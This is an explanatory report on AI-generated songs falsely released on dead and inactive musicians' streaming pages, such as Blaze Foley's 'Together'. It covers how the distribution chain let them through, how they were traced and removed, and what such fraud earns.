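# 404 Media's reporting on AI-generated songs on dead musicians' Spotify pages

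## How a song reaches an artist's page on Spotify

In July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that new AI-generated songs had appeared on the official Spotify pages of the country musicians Blaze Foley, who died in 1989, and Guy Clark, who died in 2016. According to its article *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission*, neither the musicians' labels nor their estates (the heirs or representatives who hold their rights) had agreed to this. Emanuel Maiberg, one of the four founders of the journalist-owned site, reported the story.

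Spotify is a music streaming service that pays royalties on plays. Each artist page, also called a profile, collects everything released under one musician's name. The musician, or their label or estate, runs only part of the page and has little control over the list of recordings, even though the page looks like a social media account that the musician runs.

### The route of a legitimate release

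Foley's catalogue shows how the system ought to work. His music belongs to Lost Art Records, whose owner, Craig McDonald, also manages Foley's Spotify page. MusicRadar's *I can clearly tell you that this song is not Blaze* reported that the label works with a distributor, Secretly Distribution. Spotify's *Looking to access an existing account?* explains that distributors, for a fee or a commission, handle licensing, deliver recordings to streaming services, and pay out royalties when people listen.

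Suppose the label Lost Art wants to put out an unreleased Foley recording. It prepares the audio, a cover and the metadata, which is the information delivered with the recording (artist name, title, songwriter, label and owner). Its distributor, Secretly, delivers the package to Spotify and can deliver the same package to Apple Music, Tidal and other services. Spotify uses the metadata to match the release to an artist page, and the song appears there on the release date. When someone plays it, Spotify pays the distributor, which pays Lost Art because Lost Art supplied the recording.

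The metadata therefore determines where a song appears, and the account that delivered the song determines who gets the money, regardless of who manages the page. Spotify's *Fixing problems with music metadata* tells artists to contact their label or distributor about a wrong name, title, cover or credit. It explains that Spotify cannot change these by hand because it shows music according to the metadata it receives. Apple also takes up metadata problems with the distributor. This works well enough when the label's own distributor made the mistake, but it works badly for an estate when a stranger delivered the song, because the estate has no contract with the stranger's distributor, which is the company that can correct the delivery.

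### What makes a page official

There is no artist page to claim until a distributor has delivered some music, according to The Source's *Spotify for Artists*, a distributor's guide. Once the page exists, the musician, a manager or a label can claim it through Spotify for Artists, the account system for managing artist pages. The applicant supplies a link to the artist's website or social media, and Spotify reviews the request manually, which can take a few days. Clients of some distributors get access automatically.

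For years a claimed page carried a blue tick with the words "Verified Artist". In January 2026 Spotify began replacing those words with "Registered Artist". The old wording had come to suggest more than the company intended, according to Spotify's *Updates to the verification checkmark* (2026). The mark had only ever meant that somebody had claimed the page and was actively managing it. It never guaranteed the songs, though listeners could easily have thought it did.

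The manager of a claimed page controls its presentation and can see a good deal of data. Spotify lists the artist's profile, playlists, a featured item called Artist Pick, short looping visuals for each track, and live listening figures among the features. Labels can also propose unreleased tracks to Spotify's playlist editors and see which team member made each change. Managers can't use these tools to add recordings. Distributors deliver songs to Spotify, so nobody needs the page's password to put a song there.

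For a long time, getting a song onto an artist's page did not involve the artist approving it. That has begun to change with Artist Profile Protection, a tool for reviewing releases. Houghton (2026) reported in *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* that the tool was open to every artist from 17 November 2026. In its ordinary setting, a release still goes live on schedule if the artist does nothing.

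In Spotify for Artists, a label team sees the releases whose metadata carries its own label and distributor names. A song that a stranger delivers under another label's name would therefore not appear in the team's catalogue view, even though listeners could see it on the artist's page. The team would need to check that page to find the song.

### Where the check is missing

A song called "Vibe Check" appeared on the band Wild Pink's pages, but the band's John Ross had not made it. Ross asked a journalist at the music site Hearing Things whether to change the Spotify login. The journalist thought that would probably not help, and decided to see how far a fake release could get.

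Hearing Things' *Why Is It So Easy to Flood Streaming With AI Slop?* describes how a journalist used a distributor account, which they already had for releasing their own songs, to prepare a release under Wild Pink's name. The "song" was the eleven-minute recording of the interview with Ross. The distributor asked the journalist to declare that they had the right to sell the recording and to use the name, and the journalist did. No step required a password. The journalist was able to name Wild Pink as the artist while claiming to be the songwriter and the owner of the recording, so any royalties would have gone to the journalist's bank account. The journalist completed every step except pressing the final button.

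Because the trial ended there, it shows only that the distributor's form accepted false statements. Somebody at the distributor or at Spotify might still have noticed that the recording was eleven minutes of conversation. The journalist thought there was "a decent chance" it would have gone live, which seems a fair estimate, given that "Vibe Check" had already got through. *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* (Maiberg, 2026) recounts how Maiberg later removed most of the doubt by placing an AI song on a living band's page.

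The weakness is that the distributor takes the uploader's word and Spotify takes the distributor's. Lopatto (2024) called this an "honor system" in *Not even Spotify is safe from AI slop*, an article for the technology site The Verge. Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, found that distributors often pass songs on without any authentication. Nobody has to ask the person who manages the page. Craig McDonald, who manages Foley's page, had assumed that somebody would. In RNZ's *How an AI-generated song ended up on a dead artist's Spotify page*, Maiberg recalled McDonald's view that anyone adding a new track to the page should check with him first.

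It is reasonable to expect this, but the industry had reasons not to build it. Music Week's *Amid concerns about AI fakes, Spotify trials Artist Profile Protection feature* quotes a Spotify post that gives some of the reasons. The post says open distribution lets independent musicians release music cheaply, collaborate easily and move between distributors. A strict rule would interfere with all this. When a singer makes a guest appearance on another band's record, the song needs to appear on the singer's page even though the band's label delivered it. A musician who changes distributors looks, for at least one release, like someone else using the same name.

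Distributors also have financial reasons not to police uploads strictly. Glenn McDonald, a former Spotify employee, told Lopatto that distribution is a low-margin bulk business, in which strict policing catches legitimate musicians and sorting out those mistakes is expensive. Most distributors also make their money from a share of the royalties. Andrew Batey, whose company Beatdapp sells protection against streaming fraud and so has its own interest in the subject, told Lopatto that distributors benefit from fraudulent releases even when they have no part in the fraud. However, a distributor that delivers too much junk gets into trouble with the streaming services.

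Spotify could hold back the more suspicious deliveries for a second look, since it usually has the information to identify them. Lopatto pointed out that a new album arriving from a different distributor than an artist's earlier ones, or under a different label, could trigger a review. Glenn McDonald had built tools at Spotify to detect songs that sound unlike the rest of an artist's catalogue. These signals can flag legitimate releases, such as an authorised dance remix of an Ed Sheeran song, which will not sound like Ed Sheeran. But a mistaken flag would only delay the release and take some staff time, which is much less harmful than a ban. The case for a delay is stronger for a musician who died decades ago, because new releases are rare and hardly ever urgent.

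### False releases and honest mistakes

According to Lopatto, most songs on the wrong artist's page get there by accident. Any recording on the wrong page is a misattribution. A false release is a misattribution in which someone with no right to an artist's name deliberately puts a recording on that artist's page.

A release can land on the wrong artist's page by accident when two bands share a name and the distributor sends nothing that separates them. *Another artist's release is appearing on my Spotify artist page*, a help page from the distributor AWAL, describes this as a "mapping" issue that affects every distributor. Before the current wave of AI songs, Spotify researchers Regan, Hristova and Beguerisse-Díaz (2023) wrote in *Semi-Automated Music Catalog Correction Using Audio and Metadata* that without unique identifiers some releases will inevitably end up with the wrong artist, though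 rarely.

Their system uses sound and metadata to calculate a distance between each pair of releases on a page. It then joins the releases into a tree using the shortest available links and cuts any link that is too long. In the worked example, two albums are 0.05 apart, and the third is 0.85 from one and 0.95 from the other. The tree keeps the 0.05 and 0.85 links. Cutting the 0.85 link separates the third album, which is probably by someone else. A second model then searches for the page where that album belongs.

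The second step proved much harder. The researchers asked human experts to judge about 1,000 proposed matches between a release and an artist's body of work, and even at the best settings only 45% of the proposals were right. These results date from 2023, and the researchers meant the system to assist human curators, so they don't measure what Spotify can do today. Still, the error rate helps explain why a company would hesitate to let software move albums unsupervised.

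Their work also helps explain why false releases and honest mistakes look alike to the service. In both cases, the recording's metadata has the right name, but its sound may not match the artist's. The two differ in the uploader's intention and right to use the name, and the file contains neither. Comparing sound might identify a song that doesn't belong on Blaze Foley's page, but it could not establish whether the song came from a swindler or from another musician with the same name.

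The usual fix for accidental mix-ups doesn't help much against fraud either. Spotify's *Music mixed up with another artist* recommends distributors that can attach an artist ID, a code for one particular page, to a delivery. An older answer on the company's forum promised that with such an ID, Spotify would need "no guesswork" to find the right page. This works for two bands with the same name, but an ID only specifies which page the sender intends and doesn't show that the sender is entitled to add music to it.

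On 26 September 2024, a false album appeared on the Spotify page of Standards, the band of guitarist Marcos Mena. Mena wrote to Spotify, and on 8 October the company answered that the album was "mapped correctly to the artist's page". This may well have been true of the metadata, since the delivery named Standards and the album was on the page for Standards. But Mena was asking whether the sender had the right to use the name. The album was still there on 8 November, under the band's blue tick, and was gone by 11 November.

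### Before and after AI

Lopatto found that Standards was one of many artists with false albums on their pages. Metalcore bands such as Caliban, Northlane and Silent Planet had been getting them for a while, and in autumn 2024 artists with one-word names, among them Swans, Asia, Gong and Annie, were getting them too. The band HEALTH received three in one weekend. The false Standards album listed its label as Gupta Music, which had more than 700 releases on Spotify, most of them by supposed bands with names like "Living", "Bedroom" and "Culture". Spotify traced the wave of false albums to a single licensor, Ameritz Music, and stopped working with it because it had repeatedly broken Spotify's metadata rules. Ameritz did not respond to Lopatto's request for comment.

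Lopatto concluded that someone had targeted the real artists, and the number of well-known names makes that likely. The one-word names leave a small chance that a bulk uploader picked short, common words for invented bands, and that some of the albums landed on real artists' pages because the names matched. Glenn McDonald told Lopatto that Spotify should have treated the albums as the work of new artists and given them their own pages, which would have worked whether or not the uploader was targeting real artists.

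The gap existed before AI music generators. Charley Kiefer, who heads digital strategy at the distribution arm of the label Secretly Canadian, told NPR in 2025 that the problem was "by no means" new. Batey recalled that fraudsters used to digitise obscure old albums or slightly alter existing songs, which took some work for each recording. Now anyone can make a complete song in seconds with generators such as Suno and Udio, and create the cover with an image generator. Spotify conceded in a statement to Time (*AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians*, 2026) that easily made AI tracks had worsened the problem of music on the wrong pages.

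The low cost of making songs also affects which artists uploaders target. Maiberg told RNZ that similar songs had earlier appeared under bigger names, including Beyoncé's, and suspected that the uploaders had since moved to lesser-known musicians, where fewer people would notice. A few plays on each of several hundred obscure pages may be enough to make this profitable. The imitation can be poor, because the artist's name has already brought in the listener. For example, Lopatto had been looking forward to a new Annie album, but heard birdsong when playing one that appeared.

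## What 404 Media found in July 2025, and how the songs were traced and removed

The song on Blaze Foley's page was also a poor imitation, which led to its discovery. A fan posted a picture of the new release to Reddit's "mildly infuriating" forum, where Maiberg saw it. He told RNZ the fan had complained that the song did not sound like Foley, that it was obviously AI-generated, and that Foley had been dead for decades.

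None of this was proof, because labels release old tapes long after a musician's death, and some sound unlike the records fans know. Maiberg got further than the Reddit post by asking someone who could rule out an old tape and by following a name on the release to other songs.

### From one song to three

The song, "Together", has a male singer, a piano and an electric guitar. 404 Media described it as vaguely like a new, slow country song. On the radio, Maiberg called it "horribly average music" and compared it with overproduced modern country. Foley's own recordings are earthy and lo-fi. The man on the cover is young and blond, with long spiky hair and a black leather jacket, whereas Foley had a bushy beard and a cowboy hat.

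Maiberg asked Craig McDonald at Lost Art about the song. According to Wilkins in *Spotify Caught Doing Something Unbelievably Ghoulish With AI*, McDonald already knew about it, but only because his wife had spotted it. He told 404 Media that the song was "not anywhere near Blaze's style" and that the posting had "the authenticity of an algorithm". In *Dead artist's Spotify pages are being invaded by AI*, the distributor RouteNote took this to mean that the song was not a lost or archived recording. McDonald's denial shows that the song was released without permission, since nobody else had the right to release a Foley record, but he had no way of knowing who had sent it.

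The only lead was the copyright line, which names whoever claims to own the recording. On "Together" it read "Syntax Error". Maiberg found no trace of a company by that name elsewhere online, so he searched Spotify for it and found more songs with the same line. One was "Happened To You", on the page of Guy Clark, who won a Grammy for best folk album two years before his death. It appeared the same week as "Together", again with an AI-generated picture that looked nothing like the singer. Another was "With You", under the name Dan Berk.

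Uploaders write the copyright line themselves, so it is weak evidence of ownership but better evidence of a common source. Two songs with the same odd name in that line appeared on the pages of two dead country singers in one week, so they probably came from the same person or group. However, "syntax error" is a common programming error message, and two strangers could both have used it as a joke. SoundOn, the TikTok-owned distributor that delivered "Together", could settle this by checking which account sent each song, but nobody outside the company has seen those records.

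The case for calling "With You" a false release is the weakest of the three. Blunt Magazine's *Spotify Has Been Allowing AI-Generated Songs To Be Published* pointed out that Berk is alive and still releasing music, and that he had not commented. A living musician can choose to put an AI-generated song on his own page. The copyright line links the song to the other two but doesn't show whether Berk agreed to it.

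404 Media also had the songs tested by Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes. Reality Defender found signs of AI generation in all three, according to Dexerto's *Spotify is reportedly publishing AI tracks from dead musicians*. Francis (2025), in *"AI Schlock Bot" Infiltrates Spotify, Highlights Ongoing Gen AI Issue*, quoted the company's more careful wording, "a higher-than-normal probability of AI generation", which gives no figure and doesn't define normal. Combined with the covers and the sound of "Together", this finding makes AI the likely explanation. But the complaint about Foley's page didn't depend on AI, because "Together" would have been a false release even if a session singer had recorded it in a studio.

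### From upload to removal

McDonald's team followed the industry's procedure for labels and notified its distributor, Secretly Distribution. He had heard nothing back when he spoke to 404 Media and, according to MusicRadar, had not yet contacted Spotify directly. Spotify replied only after the story was published. By the next day, Hot Press' *Spotify removes AI-generated music from deceased artists' profiles* (2025) had reported that both dead musicians' pages were clear.

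| Date in July 2025 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About Monday 14 | "Together" appears on Foley's page | Dexerto |
| Same week | "Happened To You" appears on Clark's page | MusicRadar |
| Weekend, probably 19–20 | Lost Art alerts Secretly Distribution | Dexerto |
| By Monday 21 | 404 Media publishes its story | 404 Media |
| By Tuesday 22 | Spotify has removed the Foley and Clark songs | Hot Press |

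"Together" was therefore on the page for about a week. Maiberg told RNZ on 3 August that Spotify took it down after the story appeared. That order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the press got it removed, since the label had complained over a weekend and Secretly may have passed the complaint on without telling McDonald. The journalist had an answer from Spotify within a day or so of publication, while the label had none from anyone. Maiberg said Spotify did not contact Lost Art even after the removal. Anyone who looks after a dead musician's catalogue would do well to report a false release directly to the streaming service as well as to the distributor.

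In its first reply, Spotify said it had flagged the song to SoundOn, "the distributor of the content in question", and that the song had been removed for breaking Spotify's deceptive content policy. TechRadar's *Spotify had to pull an AI-generated song* printed a longer statement, which explained that the policy forbids impersonation meant to mislead, such as copying another creator's name or image. The policy would therefore also apply to a deceptive song made without AI. In the same statement, Spotify warned that it acts against distributors who fail to police this kind of fraud, and that those with "repeated or egregious violations" can permanently lose their access. Spotify had already cut off Ameritz Music over the false albums of 2024.

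TikTok replied that it had taken down the song and closed the uploader's account, Dexerto reported. Journalists did not report what happened to "With You" or to any royalties the songs had earned.

Spotify's reply identified SoundOn as the distributor, the company that could withdraw the song. Listeners and labels could not have learned this from the page, because, as Blunt Magazine noted, the uploads did not mention SoundOn. Only Spotify could see the distributor's name, and the name in the copyright line did not help trace the song. SoundOn also delivers to Apple Music, Tidal and YouTube, so "Together" may have reached Foley's pages there too, although the July coverage dealt only with Spotify.

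### SoundOn and Syntax Error afterwards

Nobody appears to have reported any penalty for SoundOn. It was still delivering music to Spotify in April 2026, when it announced a new check on uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok's distro service SoundOn cracks down on manipulated audio via ACRCloud partnership*. The check compares each upload with known recordings and can recognise a copyrighted song even after someone has changed its speed or pitch.

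This would not have helped Foley. The software can match a sped-up hit to the original recording, but a newly generated song has no original to match. The name attached to "Together" gave it away, and an audio comparison doesn't check names.

SoundOn's identity checks are more relevant. Music Business Worldwide presented the photo ID requirement as part of the new arrangement, but ACRCloud, the audio-recognition company that supplied the software, described photo ID and a review of every track as already established. Neither gave a starting date. If these checks were in force in July 2025, the review let through a new song under the name of Blaze Foley, who died in 1989, and TikTok presumably had a real or forged identity document for the uploader. If the ID requirement came later, it might deter the next uploader. But photo ID only shows who the uploader is, so the distributor still has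 to check whether that person has the right to use Foley's name.

Spotify seems very unlikely to carry out its threat against a company as large as SoundOn over one song, or even three; Ameritz was a much easier target. SoundOn counted more than 1.1 million registered artists by September 2025, and hundreds of thousands of them had released music through it. Cutting SoundOn off would punish all of them for what a few swindlers did.

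In September 2026 the IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, launched a pledge under which distributors promise to verify uploaders' identities and rights and to vet music before delivery. The signatories included Secretly Distribution but not SoundOn, according to Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*. SoundOn's absence is only weak evidence against it, because DistroKid, TuneCore and several other large distributors were also missing, and some of the absentees belong to an older anti-fraud alliance.

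No one seems to have identified the person or company behind Syntax Error. TikTok closed an account but did not name its owner. An uploader who switched to another distributor the following week and entered a different copyright line would have been very hard to connect with the Foley song.

### Errors in the retellings

404 Media put most of its article behind a free registration wall, so many people learned of the case from other outlets. Those outlets agree closely on what McDonald said but are less reliable on what Maiberg found.

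The worst error is Wilkins's claim that Spotify itself was "using AI to publish new tunes by dead musicians". 404 Media's headline did describe Spotify as publishing the songs, in the sense of offering them to listeners, but 404 Media never accused the company in the article of making them. A stranger supplied "Together" through SoundOn.

Publications have also described Syntax Error in different ways. Blunt Magazine said it distributed Berk's song. The Next Web's *Spotify's AI songs from dead artists spark fresh outrage over exploitation* (2025) called it a company account, and The Fader's *Spotify responds after AI-generated song appears on late country singer's profile* (2025) called it a company. Maiberg had only a name on a copyright line. The distinction matters when an estate wants a song removed, because the estate would waste time writing to Syntax Error as the distributor.

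The July article documented three songs, one on Foley's page, one on Clark's and one under the name of a living musician. Maiberg suspected there were others, and there may well have been. Mixmag's *AI-generated tracks are showing up on deceased musician's Spotify pages* refers to several fake tracks on dead artists' pages, and the NPR report that Michigan Public carried that October mentions AI "songs", in the plural, on Foley's.

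The Next Web also wrote that the song vaguely resembled Foley's style. 404 Media had written only that it vaguely resembled a slow country song, and McDonald, who knew the style best, heard no likeness. Lopatto had already described false albums in 2024, so Hot Press overstated how new the case was by calling it one of the first on record in which AI-generated material had appeared on an artist's profile without consent.

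### Who should have stopped it

McDonald put the responsibility "all on Spotify". He wanted the page's manager to approve every track before it appeared, and he thought one of Spotify's engineers could make this possible if the company wanted to.

McDonald's scheme would have worked for Foley, because McDonald would have rejected "Together" at once, regardless of its distributor or copyright line. Spotify is also the only company in the chain that knows both which release is about to appear and who manages the page. TechRadar pointed out that tens of thousands of new tracks arrive every day, too many for Spotify's staff to check by hand. McDonald's scheme would instead leave each decision to someone who knows the catalogue, and that person would have very few decisions to make for a musician who died in 1989.

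404 Media quoted McDonald as saying that real fans would know instantly that the song was false, but people who didn't yet know Foley would be misled. McDonald had put the music on Spotify to share it with more people, so a false song does the most damage among the listeners he was trying to reach, who are also the least likely to report it.

The proposal has limits that McDonald did not discuss. It would not protect a page that nobody has claimed, since there is no manager to ask, and many dead musicians have no label owner like McDonald checking their pages. It would also protect Foley only on Spotify, and SoundOn could still deliver the same file to other services. "All" is too strong, because SoundOn accepted the song and, if Maiberg's reconstruction is right, an uploader's claim to be Blaze Foley. A quick web search for the name would have shown SoundOn that Foley was dead.

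Spotify said nothing about McDonald's engineering point, but eight months later it began testing an optional review of this kind, which suggests he was at least partly right.

Spotify blamed earlier stages of the distribution process. In July 2025 it named the distributor SoundOn. In October, after an AI song appeared on the page of the band Here We Go Magic, a spokesman told NPR that music travels through "a complex supply chain" and that bad actors sometimes exploit the gaps. Tidal, which had carried the same song, also pointed to third-party distributors.

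This is accurate as a description, and a sound argument supports it. A check by the distributor protects every service it delivers to. The distributor also pays the uploader, which gives it leverage over the uploader that Spotify lacks.

This complexity is much weaker as an excuse. Spotify chose to accept deliveries on the distributor's word, and its system put "Together" among Foley's real recordings. Customers can fairly blame a shop, as well as its careless wholesaler, for stocking forgeries, particularly when the shop has the real maker's contact details. The complexity also hurt McDonald, because his own distributor could not withdraw a rival's delivery.

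Charley Kiefer, of Secretly's distribution arm, blamed both streaming services and "plug and play distributors", and told NPR that the problem would probably spread unless both acted. He meant distributors that accept music from almost anyone, and NPR gave DistroKid and TuneCore as examples of the middlemen. Kiefer has an interest here, because his employer distributes for labels such as Lost Art and is a different kind of business from the distributors he criticised. He also had reason not to mention that McDonald had been waiting for a reply from Secretly.

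His answer is still the best of the three. A distributor can check who is sending a song and refuse to pay them, and a streaming service can check whether the person who runs the page wants the song there. Either check would probably have kept "Together" off Foley's page. An estate has reason to want both, because a forged ID might get someone past the first, and the second might fail if nobody has claimed the page. But since both kinds of company can act, each could also wait for the other to do so. When Maiberg got his own AI song onto a living band's page in September 2026, fourteen months after "Together", he found that neither the streaming services nor the distributors were taking responsibility.

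## How common the fraud is and what it earns

Blaze Foley's page was one of many. In June 2025, a month before "Together" appeared, someone put an AI-generated song on the page of Uncle Tupelo, the former band of Wilco singer Jeff Tweedy. Hearing Things reported that new material that sounded suspiciously like AI also appeared that year on the page of Sophie, the electro-pop musician who died in 2021. It is unclear how long the songs stayed up on either page.

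### Cases on other pages

In September 2025 a song called "Silkymoon Light" appeared on the page of Volcano Choir, a dormant band fronted by the singer Justin Vernon. The music site Stereogum noted that the artwork looked AI-generated, the lyrics were simplistic and the voice sounded only vaguely like Vernon's. Spotify took the song down after press coverage.

In October, a fake song called "Water Spring Mountain" appeared under the name of Here We Go Magic, a band that had released nothing since 2015. Its singer, Luke Temple, found out through Instagram messages from puzzled people. The song was strummed pop-rock without the band's airy synthesizers, and its picture of a waterfall also seemed to be AI-generated, Michigan Public reported. Spotify promised to remove the song after NPR asked about it, and Tidal removed its copy.

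The country singer Don Williams died in 2017. On 1 November 2025, a twelve-song album called *God and the Horses* appeared on his pages on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube, according to Saving Country Music's *Country Legend Don Williams Falls Victim to Fake "AI" Album*. Some fans at first hoped it was an archive release, but the cover looked AI-generated, every song opened with the same notes, and the copyright line named Gary Wayne Moore. The album was still up on the afternoon of 2 November.

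One reader commented under that article that they had bought the album in advance on iTunes, which had no samples to listen to. Another pointed out that YouTube's listing named the distributor, OneRPM, so an estate that can't find a song's distributor on Spotify can look for the song on YouTube.

Fake releases can also make listeners doubt real ones. When Shooter Jennings released archive recordings by his late father, Waylon, many commenters insisted the recordings were AI-generated.

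In 2026, fake songs appeared in batches under jazz musicians' names. At the end of February, a reader alerted the critic Ted Gioia to a record credited to Benny Green and Freddy Cole. Green confirmed that it was fake, but it was still streaming a week later, according to *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?* (2026) in Gioia's newsletter, The Honest Broker. A new track under the trumpeter Nat Adderley's name had no trumpet on it, and its artwork showed a bassist with three hands.

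The same reader then found nine false tracks among the 65 in his Release Radar, a playlist of new music that Spotify compiles for each listener. They included songs under the names of Abbey Lincoln and Billy Strayhorn, both dead. Nine in 65 is about 14%, but one jazz fan's playlist is weak evidence of how common the fraud is across Spotify. More importantly, Spotify's own software was recommending the songs to people likely to care about those musicians.

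Some of the imitations were better than "Together". In August 2026 the page of the saxophonist Sonny Criss, who died in 1977, had two new singles with anime girls on their covers. In *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked by AI*, Wilkins (2026) found others on the pages of the cornetist Red Nichols, the clarinettist Jimmie Noone and the singer Jean Carne, all with the copyright line "Ami bacuk". Criss's singles were jazz tunes with an alto saxophone, and Wilkins thought that without the covers they would be hard to tell from Criss's real work.

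The British folk singer Emily Portman learned of *Orca*, a false album under her name, when a fan congratulated her on it in July 2025. The song titles resembled hers, and she believed someone had trained the AI on her earlier records. AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025) also described four much cruder songs on the pages of The Sweet Enoughs, the band of the Australian musician Paul Bender. Removing the songs took between 24 hours and eight weeks, depending on the platform. Bender later compiled a list of suspect albums, many of them in dead musicians' catalogues.

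All these cases became public because somebody noticed them, so they are probably clumsier than the average fake. AFP cited an Ipsos study for the streaming service Deezer in which almost all listeners failed to tell AI-generated tracks from real ones. Fans caught "Together" and "Water Spring Mountain" because they knew the artists. A competent imitation on a page with few devoted fans could stay up for months without anyone writing about it.

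The largest count comes from Odette Child, a collective that has followed the problem since July 2026. By mid-September it had found more than 300 AI-generated tracks, or roughly four to six a day, under the names of famous musicians, other celebrities and dead jazz players, according to the French site Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d'artistes* (2026). The count includes living people as well as dead ones. It also depends on where the group looked, so it is best read as a minimum.

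### Why dead and inactive musicians attract uploaders

Temple thought his band made sense as a target because "who's to say we're even checking". An active musician looks at the artist page around every release, and fans write in when something is wrong, but a dead musician's page may have no manager. Begeek reported that Spotify acknowledges pages without active management are especially vulnerable.

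Gioia suspected that uploaders had started with jazz because its musicians have complicated discographies that few listeners know well enough to spot an addition. This explanation fits Criss and Strayhorn, whose catalogues already hold so many reissues and compilations that an unfamiliar title doesn't look odd.

There is also evidence that uploaders target artists with new releases. Music In Africa's *Sony seeks removal of 135 000 fake songs impersonating its artists* includes the argument that fakes are worst while a musician is promoting new music, because they exploit the demand the musician has created. Several AI-generated tracks with similar titles appeared around the release of Tyler, the Creator's album *Don't Tap the Glass*. In January 2026 the folk singer Ormella, who has 83,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, released a live record made in her living room as a response to AI music.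 Time reported that an AI song was on her page a few days later.

Fraudsters can have reason to target both busy and dead artists. A false song's earnings depend on how many plays it gets per day and how many days it stays up. It gets more plays per day on a busy artist's page, but it probably stays up longer on a dead artist's.

### What a false release might earn

Nobody appears to have published the earnings of any false release on a dead musician's page. Maiberg described to RNZ a scheme that gets a few plays on each of several hundred small pages, and rough arithmetic shows when it would make money.

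A Spotify play has to last only 30 seconds to generate a royalty, according to MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*. A fan who listens for half a minute can therefore earn the uploader money. Spotify divides a pool of revenue according to each rights holder's share of plays instead of paying a fixed price per play, so any per-play rate is an estimate. The example below assumes $0.003. Since 2024, a track has also needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months to earn anything.

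Suppose an uploader places one song on each of 500 pages. The figures are illustrative and leave out the distributor's charges.

| Plays per song in a year | Total plays | Spotify royalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 750,000 | $2,250 |
| 800 | 400,000 | $0 (it would be $1,200 without the threshold) |
| 8,000 | 4,000,000 | $12,000 |

So Maiberg's guess holds only if the small pages still get enough streams. Even in the first row, each page brings in only $4.50 a year. That would hardly pay for an hour of a person's time, though it might be worthwhile if software makes the songs and fills in the forms. Distribution is cheap. The Hearing Things journalist paid $3.75 a month for a DistroKid account, although someone using 500 artists' names would probably need a more expensive plan or several accounts.

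The threshold also makes the date of removal important. A song that stays up all year needs fewer than three plays a day to reach 1,000, but one that comes down after a week, as "Together" did, needs about 143. If the musician is obscure, a quick complaint could therefore stop the uploader from earning even a small payment. Uploading a whole album doesn't get around the threshold, because it applies to each track. A false album of twelve songs with 500 plays each would earn nothing from Spotify, despite having 6,000 plays in total.

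Other services have their own payment rules, so a song that earns nothing on Spotify may still earn something elsewhere. Sales bring in far more than plays. If an album download costs $10, one sale to a misled buyer brings in as much as 3,300 plays at the assumed rate, before the shop takes its share.

Dougie Brown of the trade body UK Music told AFP that platform revenues are generally low but add up because bots multiply the plays tenfold. The third row of the table applies that increase to the songs with 800 plays each, which would lift them all over the threshold and raise their total earnings from zero to $12,000. Brown was speaking about this kind of fraud in general, and nobody has shown that bots played the songs on Foley's or Williams's pages.

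### Artificial streaming, invented bands and altered recordings

Artificial streaming is plays by bots or paid accounts with no real listener, and it doesn't require using another artist's name. In March 2026, Michael Smith of North Carolina pleaded guilty to a federal wire fraud charge over an artificial streaming scheme. He had built more than a thousand accounts to play 100,000 AI-generated tracks automatically and collected $8 million in royalties from Spotify, Apple Music and other services. In *Stick Figure fought AI bootleggers over its song*, the Los Angeles Times called the case the first of its kind.

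Smith's $8 million comes to $80 a track. At $0.003 a play, that would take about 27,000 plays of each track and 2.7 billion in total, far more than unknown AI music was likely to get from real listeners. Smith had no use for a dead musician's page because he did not need to attract real listeners, but an uploader who borrows Foley's name does, at least at first. Artificial streaming slightly reduces royalties for everyone who shares the pool, including estates, while a false release also puts someone else's work into the dead musician's catalogue.

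Spotify allows AI-made music released under an invented name, and eWeek described its policy as an open door unless a song impersonates an artist. The best-known example is The Velvet Sundown, a band that does not exist. It reached nearly two million plays in summer 2025 before its makers admitted that the music was synthetic, according to eWeek. The makers had also distributed AI-generated photographs of the imaginary members, according to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI-generated* (2026). *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026) reported that Spotify later chose to label such acts instead of banning them.

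Two million plays at the assumed rate would be worth about $6,000, more than twice what the 500 pages earn in the first row of the table. An invented band can evidently earn more than a stolen name. But very few invented bands can expect the publicity that The Velvet Sundown got, and most unknown acts lack the existing listeners that a dead musician's name brings.

An estate might also face a kind of fraud that doesn't show up on the artist's page. In *AI Bots Stole My Music*, Lyman-Schmidt (2026) described finding his folk duo Makeshift Hammer's recordings on an album by "Carey Dupont", with the songs sped up or slowed down and the titles slightly changed. In April 2026, an AI-altered version of "Angels Above Me" by the reggae band Stick Figure went viral as "Run Run River", with no mention of the band. The band's team estimated the loss at around 25 million paid plays, or $75,000 at $0.003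 each. Copies like these use the artist's recording without the artist's name, so finding them requires searching by sound.

### What the industry totals count

Deezer estimated in April 2026 that it was receiving 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all new music, which implies about 170,000 total uploads a day. The estimate covers AI-generated tracks released under any name, including those of invented bands and of people who openly release their own AI songs.

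The Los Angeles Times reported that 85% of those tracks were fraudulent, which is probably a mistake. GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) explained that Deezer's earlier figure of about 70% was the share of plays of AI-generated tracks that came from bots. If the 85% also refers to plays, it measures artificial streaming, not how many uploads misuse an artist's name. AI-generated tracks attracted less than 3% of plays on Deezer. If that share includes plays by bots, real people's listening to AI music would be less than 0.5% of all plays.

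In September 2025 Spotify wrote that it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous twelve months, a sentence which BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules* quoted in full. MusicRadar's headline called these 75 million AI tracks, and TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) dated the removals to 2025 alone. Spotify's sentence supports neither version. The spam included mass uploads, duplicates with altered metadata and tracks lasting just over 30 seconds, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. People can do all of this without using AI or uploading to another artist's page.

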